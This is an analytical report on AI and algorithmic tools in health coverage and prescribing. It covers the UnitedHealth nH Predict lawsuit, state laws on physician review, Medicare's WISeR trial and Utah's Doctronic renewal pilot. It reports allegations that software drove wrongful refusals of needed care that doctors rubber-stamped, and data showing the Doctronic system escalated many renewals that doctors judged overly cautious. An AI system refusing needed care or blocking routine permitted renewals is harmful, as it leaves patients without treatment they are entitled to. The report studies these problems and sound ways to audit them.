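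The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the forecast in place of doctors' judgement to cut off or refuse cover for care that patients still needed. They also allege that more than 90 percent of appealed refusals were reversed, which they present as the tool's error rate, and that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions and calls the allegation a "faulty premise".

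A forecast can influence a refusal without formally deciding it. If an insurer rates its staff by how closely patients' stays match the forecast, those employees have a reason to recommend ending cover on the predicted day. The medical director then receives a case that other employees have already prepared for refusal. The plaintiffs hope to learn from UnitedHealth's records, among other things, whether the company did this.

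In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim allowed part of the case to continue, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. He dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them, but kept the claims for breach of contract, which rest on UnitedHealth's written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth then asked to begin with evidence about the named patients only, but a magistrate judge refused (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2025).

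In March 2026, the same magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must also hand over projected savings, records of how it paid and evaluated the staff who recommend care, and its internal AI Review Board's files on the tool. UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of medical directors and care coordinators had taken part in decisions to issue notices ending cover.

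Under the discovery order, UnitedHealth may withhold nH Predict's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what the company wanted from the tool without being able to rerun its forecasts. This only partly supports the view of the law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, that the order is a sign courts may make insurers reveal the inner workings of such tools.

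In that order, the court also cited an October 2024 Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is reason to investigate but weak evidence that the tool caused wrong refusals. The company changed more than its software when it brought in naviHealth, and a higher refusal rate does not show which refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth also gave evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for two kinds of post-acute care, rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals.

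Whether nH Predict made the coverage decisions is still undecided, because the magistrate judge left that question for later. In May 2026 the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the timetable for evidence and class certification. By August the two sides were arguing about damages (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The plaintiffs say members overpaid for their insurance, and UnitedHealth wants to add the defence that plaintiffs cannot use a lawsuit to challenge rates filed with a regulator.

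Both lawsuits rely on promises in the insurers' own documents, which are a fragile basis for oversight because an insurer could promise less in future documents. Statutes can set duties that the insurer cannot remove.

### What the law asks of the doctor who signs

Section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, which predates the state's law on AI, allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request on grounds of medical necessity. The subsection does not specify which records this person must read or set a minimum review time. Even so, the judge in the Cigna case held that the patients had adequately alleged a violation, because a doctor who averages 1.2 seconds per request cannot oversee the algorithm. Maryland's insurance regulator took a similar view of its own law, which requires company doctors to be objective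 and flexible. It wrote to ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply.

Newer laws state the reviewer's duties in more detail. California's Senate Bill 1120 took effect in January 2025, and Arizona's House Bill 2175 took effect in July 2026. *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, which Knight wrote for CureIS Healthcare, a vendor to health plans, summarises the Arizona law's requirements. In 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 815, which bans adverse determinations by AI.

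| Law | Who decides a refusal | What the reviewer must do | Audit of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or competent licensed professional | Consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances | The regulator may inspect the tool, and the insurer must review its performance periodically |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director | Review each refusal individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on another source's recommendation | None in Knight's summary |
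| Texas SB 815 | AI may not decide, wholly or partly | The ban itself sets no steps for the reviewer | The state insurance department may audit the insurer's system |

California comes closest to setting the minimum evidence a doctor must review, because its law requires the doctor to consider the patient's history, and looking only at billing codes would not meet that requirement. The law also covers AI, algorithms and other software tools, so an insurer gains little by arguing that a lookup list is not an algorithm. Arizona explicitly requires the doctor to exercise independent judgement. All three provisions require more than a doctor's name on the refusal, but none requires the insurer to have independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals.

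A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds plainly breaks Arizona's rule on individual review. It is harder to tell whether a doctor complies if they open each file for 40 seconds and accept every refusal the software proposes, because the signature does not show whether they exercised independent judgement or deferred to the software. Regulators could ask which documents the doctor opened and how often the doctor rejected a proposed refusal. They could also test the doctor by planting wrong refusals in the queue, as researchers planted errors in drafted replies.

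According to Knight, most health plans can produce a log entry showing that someone looked at a past decision, but far fewer can show the data, rules and recommendation as they stood at the time. The claim comes from a vendor to health plans, which may have an interest in describing the problem that way, and the article cites no survey. If the claim is right, regulators will struggle to enforce Arizona's law because they will have no way to judge what the medical director could have known.

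State laws may also leave many patients unprotected. In the UnitedHealth case, federal Medicare law displaced several of the state claims. In the Cigna case, the judge agreed that ERISA blocks state-law claims for lost benefits under an employer's plan. A California statute may therefore do little for a Medicare Advantage member in the state, even if the member's insurer uses the same software and doctors as a plan that the statute covers.

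### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

Patients and their clinicians can appeal a refusal. Appeals resemble an audit, because someone examines the decision again, often with more evidence, and records whether it was right. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the most recent national figures for Medicare Advantage. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or providers appealed 11.5 percent of those refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the refusals that were appealed.

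A high reversal rate does not establish that a similar share of all refusals are wrong. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers reasoned in this direction in a 2023 letter to Cigna, ProPublica reported. She cited a reversal rate of about 80 percent for refused prior authorizations and wrote that, if the figures were "at all illustrative" of Cigna's commercial plans, PxDx was making people pay for care that their insurance should cover. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case make a similar inference when they treat the reversal rate as the tool's error rate.

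The inference fails because patients choose which refusals to appeal. At the 2024 rates, 115 of every 1,000 refusals go to appeal and insurers reverse 93 of them. Nobody looks again at the other 885. If all 885 were correct, the share of wrong refusals would be 93 in 1,000, or 9.3 percent. If all 885 were wrong, it would be 978 in 1,000, or 97.8 percent. The appeals data fit either extreme and everything between them:

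| Share of the 885 unappealed refusals that are wrong | Wrong refusals per 1,000 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 93 | 9.3 percent |
| 20 percent | 270 | 27.0 percent |
| 40 percent | 447 | 44.7 percent |
| 100 percent | 978 | 97.8 percent |

People probably appeal more often when their doctor thinks the refusal is clearly wrong, which would make unappealed refusals sounder on average than appealed ones. But people also give up because they are ill, do not know they can appeal, or decide a few hundred dollars is not worth the trouble. Former Cigna employees told ProPublica that the company knew many patients would simply pay. Refusals that go unappealed for those reasons may be as faulty as the ones people appeal.

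When fewer people appeal, the reversal rate is a weaker guide to how many refusals were wrong. If 0.2 percent of refusals are appealed and 90 percent of those are reversed, as the UnitedHealth complaint would suggest, then 10,000 refusals produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Depending on how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong, the error rate could be anything from 0.18 to 99.98 percent.

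Even these ranges assume that every appeal is decided correctly. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the original request lacked required documents, in which case the reviewer may have been right to refuse on the evidence available. Insurers also uphold wrong refusals, as Cigna did at van Terheyden's first appeal. In KFF's data, the insurer that refused the request also decides the appeal.

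Comparisons between insurers have the same weakness. At Kaiser, patients appealed 1.6 percent of refusals and won 51 percent of those appeals, so the insurer reversed about 0.8 percent of all its refusals, compared with 9.3 percent for Medicare Advantage as a whole. Kaiser may refuse more accurately, or its members may appeal less, perhaps because it runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group. In traditional Medicare, 28.7 percent of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022, but that programme requires prior authorization for far fewer services, and different ones.

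Reversal rates can still be a useful warning. If reversals for one type of scan suddenly double, the insurer should find out why. But reversal rates are much less suitable as a target. KFF describes proposed legislation that would penalise insurers when appeals overturn too many of their refusals. An insurer could avoid the penalty by refusing more carefully, but also by rejecting more appeals or making them harder to file.

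### Re-reviewing refusals at random

Re-reviewing a random sample would supply the missing information, because it would include refusals that nobody contested. An auditor could draw 400 of the unappealed refusals and give independent doctors the full medical records. If the doctors found 20 percent of them wrong, the true share among unappealed refusals would probably lie between 16 and 24 percent. Counting the 93 reversals per 1,000 as errors too would put the overall error rate between about 23 and 31 percent, a far narrower range than 9.3 to 97.8 percent. At half an hour per case, the work would take 200 hours, twice what Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on 300,000 refusals.

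The auditor can remove the insurer's decision from each file and mix in some approved requests, so that reviewers neither defer to the insurer nor hunt for faults. The reviewers should also work for someone other than the insurer. Two of them should judge some of the same cases separately, since doctors often disagree about what is medically necessary. If two reviewers disagree on a tenth of the cases, an error rate of a few percent may reflect ordinary differences of opinion.

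For each case, the reviewers need to judge whether the refusal was right on the information the insurer had, and whether it was right on the full record. If it was wrong only on the full record, the remedy may be to ask the clinician for missing documents before refusing, rather than to change the rule. Appeal statistics do not separate these two kinds of error.

The sample also needs to cover different services and groups of patients. Medicare's current data do not break down refusals by type of service, so a high error rate for nursing care could go unnoticed among millions of sound decisions about other requests. The agency is collecting more detailed data in a pilot this year and expects to require them from all plans in 2027, according to KFF. Those data would help an auditor decide where to draw more cases, but would not show which refusals were wrong.

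A re-review can also help patients outside the sample. If the reviewers find that a rule causes vitamin D tests to be refused for people with unexplained bone pain, the insurer can search its records for every claim refused under that rule. It can then pay the wrongly refused ones, including those that nobody appealed.

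## Medicare's trial in which only refusals need a clinician

Traditional Medicare has seldom required doctors to get permission before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, changed that for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should cover a treatment. A clinician must review every refusal, but the software may approve a request on its own.

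### From the doctor's request to the decision

The 13 services include skin substitutes for chronic wounds, steroid injections into the spine for pain, implanted nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. CMS chose services that it considers prone to fraud and waste, and that can harm patients who do not need them. Skin substitutes made up $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on these services nationwide in 2024, according to KFF figures in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. One company handles each state: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

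Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a spinal injection. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the doctor sends the request and supporting records to Innovaccer, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. Innovaccer first checks that the request is complete. If the patient's Medicare number is missing, the company dismisses the request without considering whether the patient needs the injection. Otherwise it compares the records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. An approval is valid for 120 days. If the company concludes that the request does not meet the rules, one of its clinicians must review the case and agree before it sends the refusal.

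The guide tells companies to use both technology and clinicians on requests, but requires a clinician's review only for refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives the aim as "auto-approvals" wherever possible. The rule doesn't cover dismissals, so a patient may wait for an injection because of a clerical error that no clinician has seen, much like the Utah patient whose label the software cannot read.

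The doctor can also skip the request, treat the patient and send the bill. Medicare then holds the claim while the company examines the records, and a refusal at that stage can leave the doctor or the patient with the cost. If the doctor sends the request first, is refused and treats the patient anyway, Medicare denies the claim, and a formal appeal is possible only after that denial. Patients who will not risk the bill therefore cannot appeal, and their doctors can only send the request again.

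### A quarter of the savings

CMS pays the companies for refusals but not for approvals. For each refusal, it takes the average amount Medicare pays for the service and related care in that region, then subtracts a discount for the share of such claims that Medicare was already refusing as medically unnecessary in 2025. The company gets 25 percent of the rest, adjusted for quality. If the average is $10,000 and the discount is 10 percent, a refusal earns the company up to $2,250.

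The company earns nothing from a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and wins approval, and CMS takes the payment back if an appeal succeeds. The company also bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS argues that these rules discourage inappropriate refusals, and they do make it unprofitable to refuse a request that the doctor will pursue. But the company still profits from a wrong refusal if the doctor gives up. If doctors give up on three in ten wrong refusals, the company earns an average of $675 per wrong refusal in this example, before review costs.

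CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, an advocacy newsletter that opposes the trial. The regional contractors that normally review Medicare claims don't have this incentive, because Medicare pays them for the cost of their reviews.

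The adjustment for quality is small. A company that earns at least 85 percent of the available quality points receives full payment, one that earns 60 to 84 percent receives 95 percent of full payment, and one that earns less than 60 percent receives 90 percent. A company in the lowest group could make up the loss with about 11 percent more refusals that are not overturned.

### What CMS checks

| Check | How it works | What it examines |
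|---|---|---|
| Clinician's review | A clinician at the company with relevant expertise reviews every refusal | Individual refusals |
| Response times | Three days for an ordinary request, two for an urgent one | Totals |
| Accuracy audits | CMS compares decisions with the coverage rules and counts the result towards the quality score | Individual decisions, then a total |
| Resubmission | Doctors can resubmit without limit and ask to speak to a specialist at the company | Individual refusals that doctors contest |
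| Appeal | The ordinary Medicare process, after a denied claim | Individual refusals that someone contests |
| Exemption | Doctors with at least ten requests and 90 percent approvals stop needing permission | Totals, then up to ten claims a year |
| Penalties | Lower pay, a corrective action plan or removal from the trial | Mostly totals |

The accuracy audits are the only check from outside the company that does not depend on a doctor or patient contesting a refusal. CMS describes them as a guard against inappropriate refusals. It does not say in its published answers how many decisions the auditors examine or whether they review approvals.

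The exemption saves careful doctors a lot of paperwork, but it depends on the companies making the right decisions. A doctor whose requests meet the rules only 80 percent of the time has a 38 percent chance of getting at least nine out of ten approved, even if the company judges each one correctly. If the software also approves requests it should have refused, more such doctors will qualify. They then don't need permission for at least a year, during which the company may ask for records on no more than ten of their claims. The company also has a reason to refuse requests it should approve, because it can't earn anything from an exempt doctor.

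### Refusals, delays and fewer treatments

Much of the public evidence comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes how CMS has run the trial. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) introduced about 1,000 pages of CMS records, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) added over 800 more in October. The records mainly cover the trial's first months, when its problems were probably at their worst.

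EFF reports that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report* gives a 47 percent approval rate up to 30 March for one contractor in Washington, the state Virtix serves. In Texas, federal and company officials estimated that 62 percent of requests were approved at the first attempt, according to a Washington Post investigation cited in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*.

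These rates do not show how many refusals were wrong. CMS chose services that it believed doctors overuse, so a sound review would refuse a fair number. Some requests also fail because a document is missing. A count of reversed refusals would help a little, although doctors choose which refusals to contest. EFF's account of the records does not include that count. In June, Democratic lawmakers asked CMS for comprehensive data on how well the model works, according to Bloomberg Law's *Democrats Press Oz for Transparency on AI Medicare Denials* (2026).

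There is more evidence about delays. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter from Genzeon, some for as long as 23 days. In Arizona, CMS learned in late February that Zyter had sent no decision letters. Genzeon accepted "full responsibility", while Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. CMS has since required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the three-day limit, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

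CMS can detect most of these failures by checking dates and counting letters, without opening a patient's file. In one letter, CMS also told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Someone would have to read the patients' records to find out whether those refusals were wrong.

The broadest study of the results is a research letter by Neprash and Barnett, which JAMA published in October 2026. They compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent from their level before the trial, and the other services by 19.5 percent. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*,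 they found no significant change in services that did not need permission. This makes it more likely that the trial caused the fall.

Neprash said the study could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The fall may include refusals, treatments delayed past June, and care that doctors decided not to request. An audit of the companies' decisions would miss the last group, because the companies made no decisions about it.

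### The critics and CMS's replies

Sixteen Washington hospitals reported in an April survey that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, released the survey, which the state's hospital association provided. Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that doctors at the University of Washington describe "blanket denials" and patients waiting in pain. The hospitals and doctors have a stake in the trial because it causes them to lose income and staff time, but the CMS letters support their complaints about delay.

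Congress has not agreed on what to do about the trial. In May, its audit office found that CMS should have submitted the trial to lawmakers before it took effect. In June, a Republican-led House committee approved a ban on federal money for it, but that bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary spending law that keeps the trial running expires on 11 December 2026.

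CMS replies that the trial leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergency care. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* quotes Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of the trial, as saying the aim was to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care". The letters show that long delays occurred despite this aim.

CMS responds to fears about AI mainly by saying that a clinician has to review each refusal. Critics reply that busy clinicians may defer to the software. Cohere, the Texas company, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to deny care. But software that approves the easy requests also determines which ones a clinician will consider refusing. A clinician who sees only the requests that software would not approve may come to expect a fault in each.

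### Errors that a review of refusals cannot find

Consider 1,000 requests, of which the software approves 800 and sends 200 to clinicians. The clinicians approve 50 of these and refuse 150. An independent auditor then examines all 150 refusals and finds that 15 were wrong. If the clinicians' 50 approvals were right, CMS knows that the software was mistaken to question 65 of the 200 requests. It knows nothing about the other 800:

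| Share of the 800 automatic approvals that are wrong | Wrong decisions per 1,000 requests | Share of unjustified requests the software caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 23 | 94 percent |
| 5 percent | 55 | 77 percent |
| 10 percent | 95 | 63 percent |

The auditor finds 15 errors in 150 refusals in every row. Examining the refusals more carefully would not help, because the missing information is in the approval files, which nobody opened. Complaints will not supply it either, because doctors and patients have little reason to object to an approval.

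About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was fully functional. The company called this "the only path available" because CMS had decided not to delay the start. An audit of refusals under this arrangement would find no errors because there would be no refusals to examine.

The usual defence of one-sided review, and the reasoning behind the Texas law, is that a wrong refusal can deny needed care while a wrong approval mostly wastes money. Checking the 800 approvals would also take clinicians 200 hours at 15 minutes each, and patients with sound requests would wait longer if the checks had to happen before approvals took effect.

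The companies also have a financial reason to look for wrong approvals, because each one costs them a possible payment. This incentive is strongest for expensive services. If Medicare pays $400 for a treatment, a refusal earns the company at most $100. That may not cover a clinician's time, so the company may prefer to let the software approve doubtful requests.

The defence is weaker for these 13 services than for most others, because a wrong approval can also injure a patient. CMS cites pain, bleeding and infection as possible harms of inappropriate procedures. If a patient has an unnecessary nerve stimulator implanted, Medicare could recover the money, but that would not undo the harm. Wrong approvals may also cluster, because a dishonest supplier who learns what wording the software accepts can use it in hundreds of requests. Enough approvals will earn that supplier an exemption.

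Sampling approvals would reveal such errors without making every patient wait. A random 5 percent of the 800 is 40 files, which would take ten hours to review at the same pace. An approval is valid for 120 days, so a quick reviewer could sometimes warn the doctor before the operation. The reviewers should not see the original decisions or work for the companies, as in a re-review of insurers' refusals. Here, the companies would gain from turning approvals into refusals.

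CMS would also have to decide what to do when a reviewer finds a wrong approval. If it withdrew payment each time, doctors would lose the main benefit the trial offers them, which is being able to rely on an approval. It could instead honour the approval unless there was fraud, correct the software, and search for similar requests.

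## Prescription renewals in Utah that company doctors approve first

In Utah's pilot with the telehealth company Doctronic, a doctor currently has to approve every renewal before the prescription reaches a pharmacy. Medicare's trial, by contrast, lets software approve treatment alone and requires a clinician only for refusals. Utah's requirement is temporary because the pilot is being released in stages. The doctors' decisions protect current patients and provide the main evidence on whether later patients will need a doctor's approval.

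The pilot is the first state-approved programme in the US that lets an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

### What the software knows about the patient

Suppose a woman takes apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, for an irregular heartbeat. The drug is on the list of 192 in the agreement between Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The software may renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not change the dose. Each step of the renewal relies on different information and leaves something unknown:

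| Step | What the software relies on | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An outside identity service | Whether she still needs the drug |
| Photograph | The name, drug and dose on the bottle or old label | Whether a doctor has since stopped the drug |
| Pharmacy records | Prescriptions recorded by the Surescripts network | Test results, and notes from a recent hospital stay |
| Medical questions | Her own answers | Anything she forgets or has not been told |
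| Decision | Clinical guidelines, applied to all of the above | Errors carried over from earlier steps |
| Escalation to a doctor | Conflicting information, complexity, or a request from her or the pharmacist | Risks the software failed to recognise |

If her kidneys have deteriorated since her last visit, she may need a different dose, and a doctor who sees only what the software collected would probably miss this too.

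In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three ways to deal with this gap. It could require Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or give the patient a free telehealth appointment. It could require the company to recommend one of these, let patients decline, and record their reasons. Or it could leave the pilot as it was. The office recommended letting patients decline, partly because a strict rule would exclude people whose records can't be obtained. It cites an estimate that 22.1 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

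The office also argued that doctors often approve ordinary renewals with little information. Those covering for colleagues approve them from a queue with limited review of recent tests. Utah already allows pharmacists to dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. These comparisons are fair because the alternative to the software is often a hurried doctor. But the office conceded that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember them, and that a patient's medical history matters most in long-term treatment.

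The office's other main argument is weaker. It said a full record would add only modest safety because the drug list already excludes medicines that require routine laboratory monitoring. But the same memorandum proposes that patients on apixaban have current laboratory results on file before Doctronic releases a renewal. It also proposes a blood test for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug. The office evidently thinks the pharmacy record is not enough for these drugs, at least.

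Under the proposal, the software would ask the woman on apixaban about unusual bruising, blood in her urine, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned surgery. If she answered yes to any of these, a doctor would decide. Her first renewal would last 30 days, and she would have to see a doctor at about day 90 and twice a year after that.

It is unclear how much of this is in force. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that Doctronic may no longer renew flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, or products containing the sedative butalbital. It lists no other changes to the permitted drugs or to the questions patients must answer. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the Medical Licensing Board, lists better access to health records and continuity of care among the pilot's improvements but gives no details.

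### When doctors stop approving first

The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What Doctronic's doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, after the fact |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, with a separate analysis of escalated cases each quarter |

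In August 2026, Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check only 10 percent of cases in phase two, which would leave about 900 of the 1,000 patients without a doctor's review. The signed agreement, however, requires review of every decision in that phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) also describes full review in phase two, with sampling only in phase three. The office can amend the plan in writing, but its published list of changes does not include a cut to phase-two review, so the full-review requirement appears to still apply.

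The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy changed the condition for leaving phase one. It says the pilot was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has approved the move. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, such as cardiovascular drugs, mental health drugs and eye drugs. If those are the groups, doctors will approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance instead of 250. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described a threshold of 250 per class in January, so the company may already have been following this rule before it was added to the contract.

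The new rule makes sense, because 250 sound renewals of blood pressure drugs are little evidence of how the software handles antidepressants. It also allows the pilot to be in two phases at once. If a patient renews both drugs in one sitting, a doctor might approve the antidepressant in advance but the blood pressure drug only later. The office did not say in its answers whether the 1,000 patients in phase two will also be counted separately for each group.

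Counting prescriptions rather than patients weakens the test somewhat. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the software overlooks one woman's kidney disease, it may make the same mistake on three of her drugs, so her three prescriptions provide less information than prescriptions for three different patients. Another problem is how much 250 or even 1,000 cases can prove about rare errors.

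The agreement also sets no minimum for any of its phase one measures, which include the share of requests the software approves, how often doctors agree and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that clinical pilots ordinarily have to meet a numeric agreement rate before they advance. Because the agreement gives no such rate for Doctronic, outsiders cannot tell whether 91 percent is a pass.

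The pilot was probably still in phase one in October 2026. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that doctors were reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare still placed the pilot in phase one in August. The most recent report, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo, says a doctor must approve each recommendation, but the article may rely on older accounts.

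The agreement's initial 12 months ran to late October 2026. The office says it must decide whether to continue the agreement, which does not renew automatically. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had kept the programme after the board's protest, but did not mention an extension.

### What 91 and 97 percent measure

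In May 2026, the office published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For the remaining 9 percent, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They judged 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious.

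A second doctor then looked at the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97 percent of recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages give roughly these numbers:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 655 |
| Software recommends renewal, only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
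| Software recommends renewal, neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| Software escalates, doctor finds this appropriate | 193 |
| Software escalates, doctor finds this overly cautious | 87 |

Neither trade report gives the actual number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. That number affects how precise the agreement rate is. If doctors agreed with 91 of 100 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 95 percent, but if they agreed with 910 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 89 to 93 percent.

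The 97 percent figure is generous because the company sent a second doctor only the cases in which the first doctor disagreed with the software. The second doctor could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Even siding with the software in two-thirds of those cases, chosen at random, would have raised the rate from 91 to about 97 percent.

A fair second reading would include renewals that the first doctor approved. Suppose the second doctor had also read those 655 and questioned 5 percent of them, or about 33. Both doctors would then have accepted 622 of the 720 recommended renewals, or 86 percent. The same software would score 91 percent if only the first doctor's decision counted, and 97 percent if either doctor's approval were enough.

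The published results do not establish how often doctors agree with each other, so they cannot support the state's stronger claim, made in its slides, that clinicians agree with the software "as often as they agree with each other". The second doctors saw only disputed cases, and in those they mostly disagreed with the first doctor. How often doctors agree matters because nobody can expect software to agree with doctors more often than doctors agree among themselves. To measure this, the company would need two doctors to judge the same randomly chosen cases separately, as in a re-review of insurers' refusals.

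Many disputed cases could be checked more directly. If the first doctor asked for a kidney test and the second thought it unnecessary, the test result would help show who was right. The trade reports do not mention what the extra information showed.

Some agreement also arises by chance, because both the software and the doctors recommend renewal in most cases. If "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the prescription, the software and the first doctor agreed on 848 of the 1,000 requests, or 85 percent. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of requests and the doctors in about 74 percent. Two reviewers who approved at those rates without looking at any patient would still agree about 61 percent of the time (0.72 × 0.742 + 0.28 × 0.258). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. In this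 case, kappa is (0.848 − 0.606) ÷ (1 − 0.606), or about 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Such corrections cannot account for errors that the software and the doctor share. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a new painkiller, the doctor could agree with the renewal in good faith, and the case would count as a success. The agreement calls for reviewers to check the accuracy of the medication history and the screening for drug interactions, as well as the decision. To do that properly, they would need to speak to some of the patients or read their full records.

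Even so, 91 percent is better evidence than the figure officials cited earlier. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that they had cited company data in which the software's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99 percent of cases. The company's proposal to the state gives a figure of 99.2 percent for treatment plans, from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations. In that study, the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so neither number measures how well the software handles a drug someone has taken for years.

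### How serious the errors are, and what happens if caution falls

In an agreement rate, a disagreement over a missing cholesterol result counts the same as one over a dangerous drug interaction, so Doctronic also rated the risk in cases where its software and its doctors differed. In an update about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that the ratings ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents to the office.

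Both findings are encouraging, but they cover only part of the risk. The company did the rating, and it could not rate errors that its doctors had also missed. A doctor had approved every renewal, so the absence of serious incidents reflects the work of the software and doctors together. That finding also depends on people reporting harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report adverse outcomes that it "becomes aware" of, but not to contact every patient some weeks later to ask about them.

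Overcaution is the more visible fault in the data. In the example of 1,000 requests, 87 patients had to wait for a doctor who then considered the escalation unnecessary. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more, but the state, in a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

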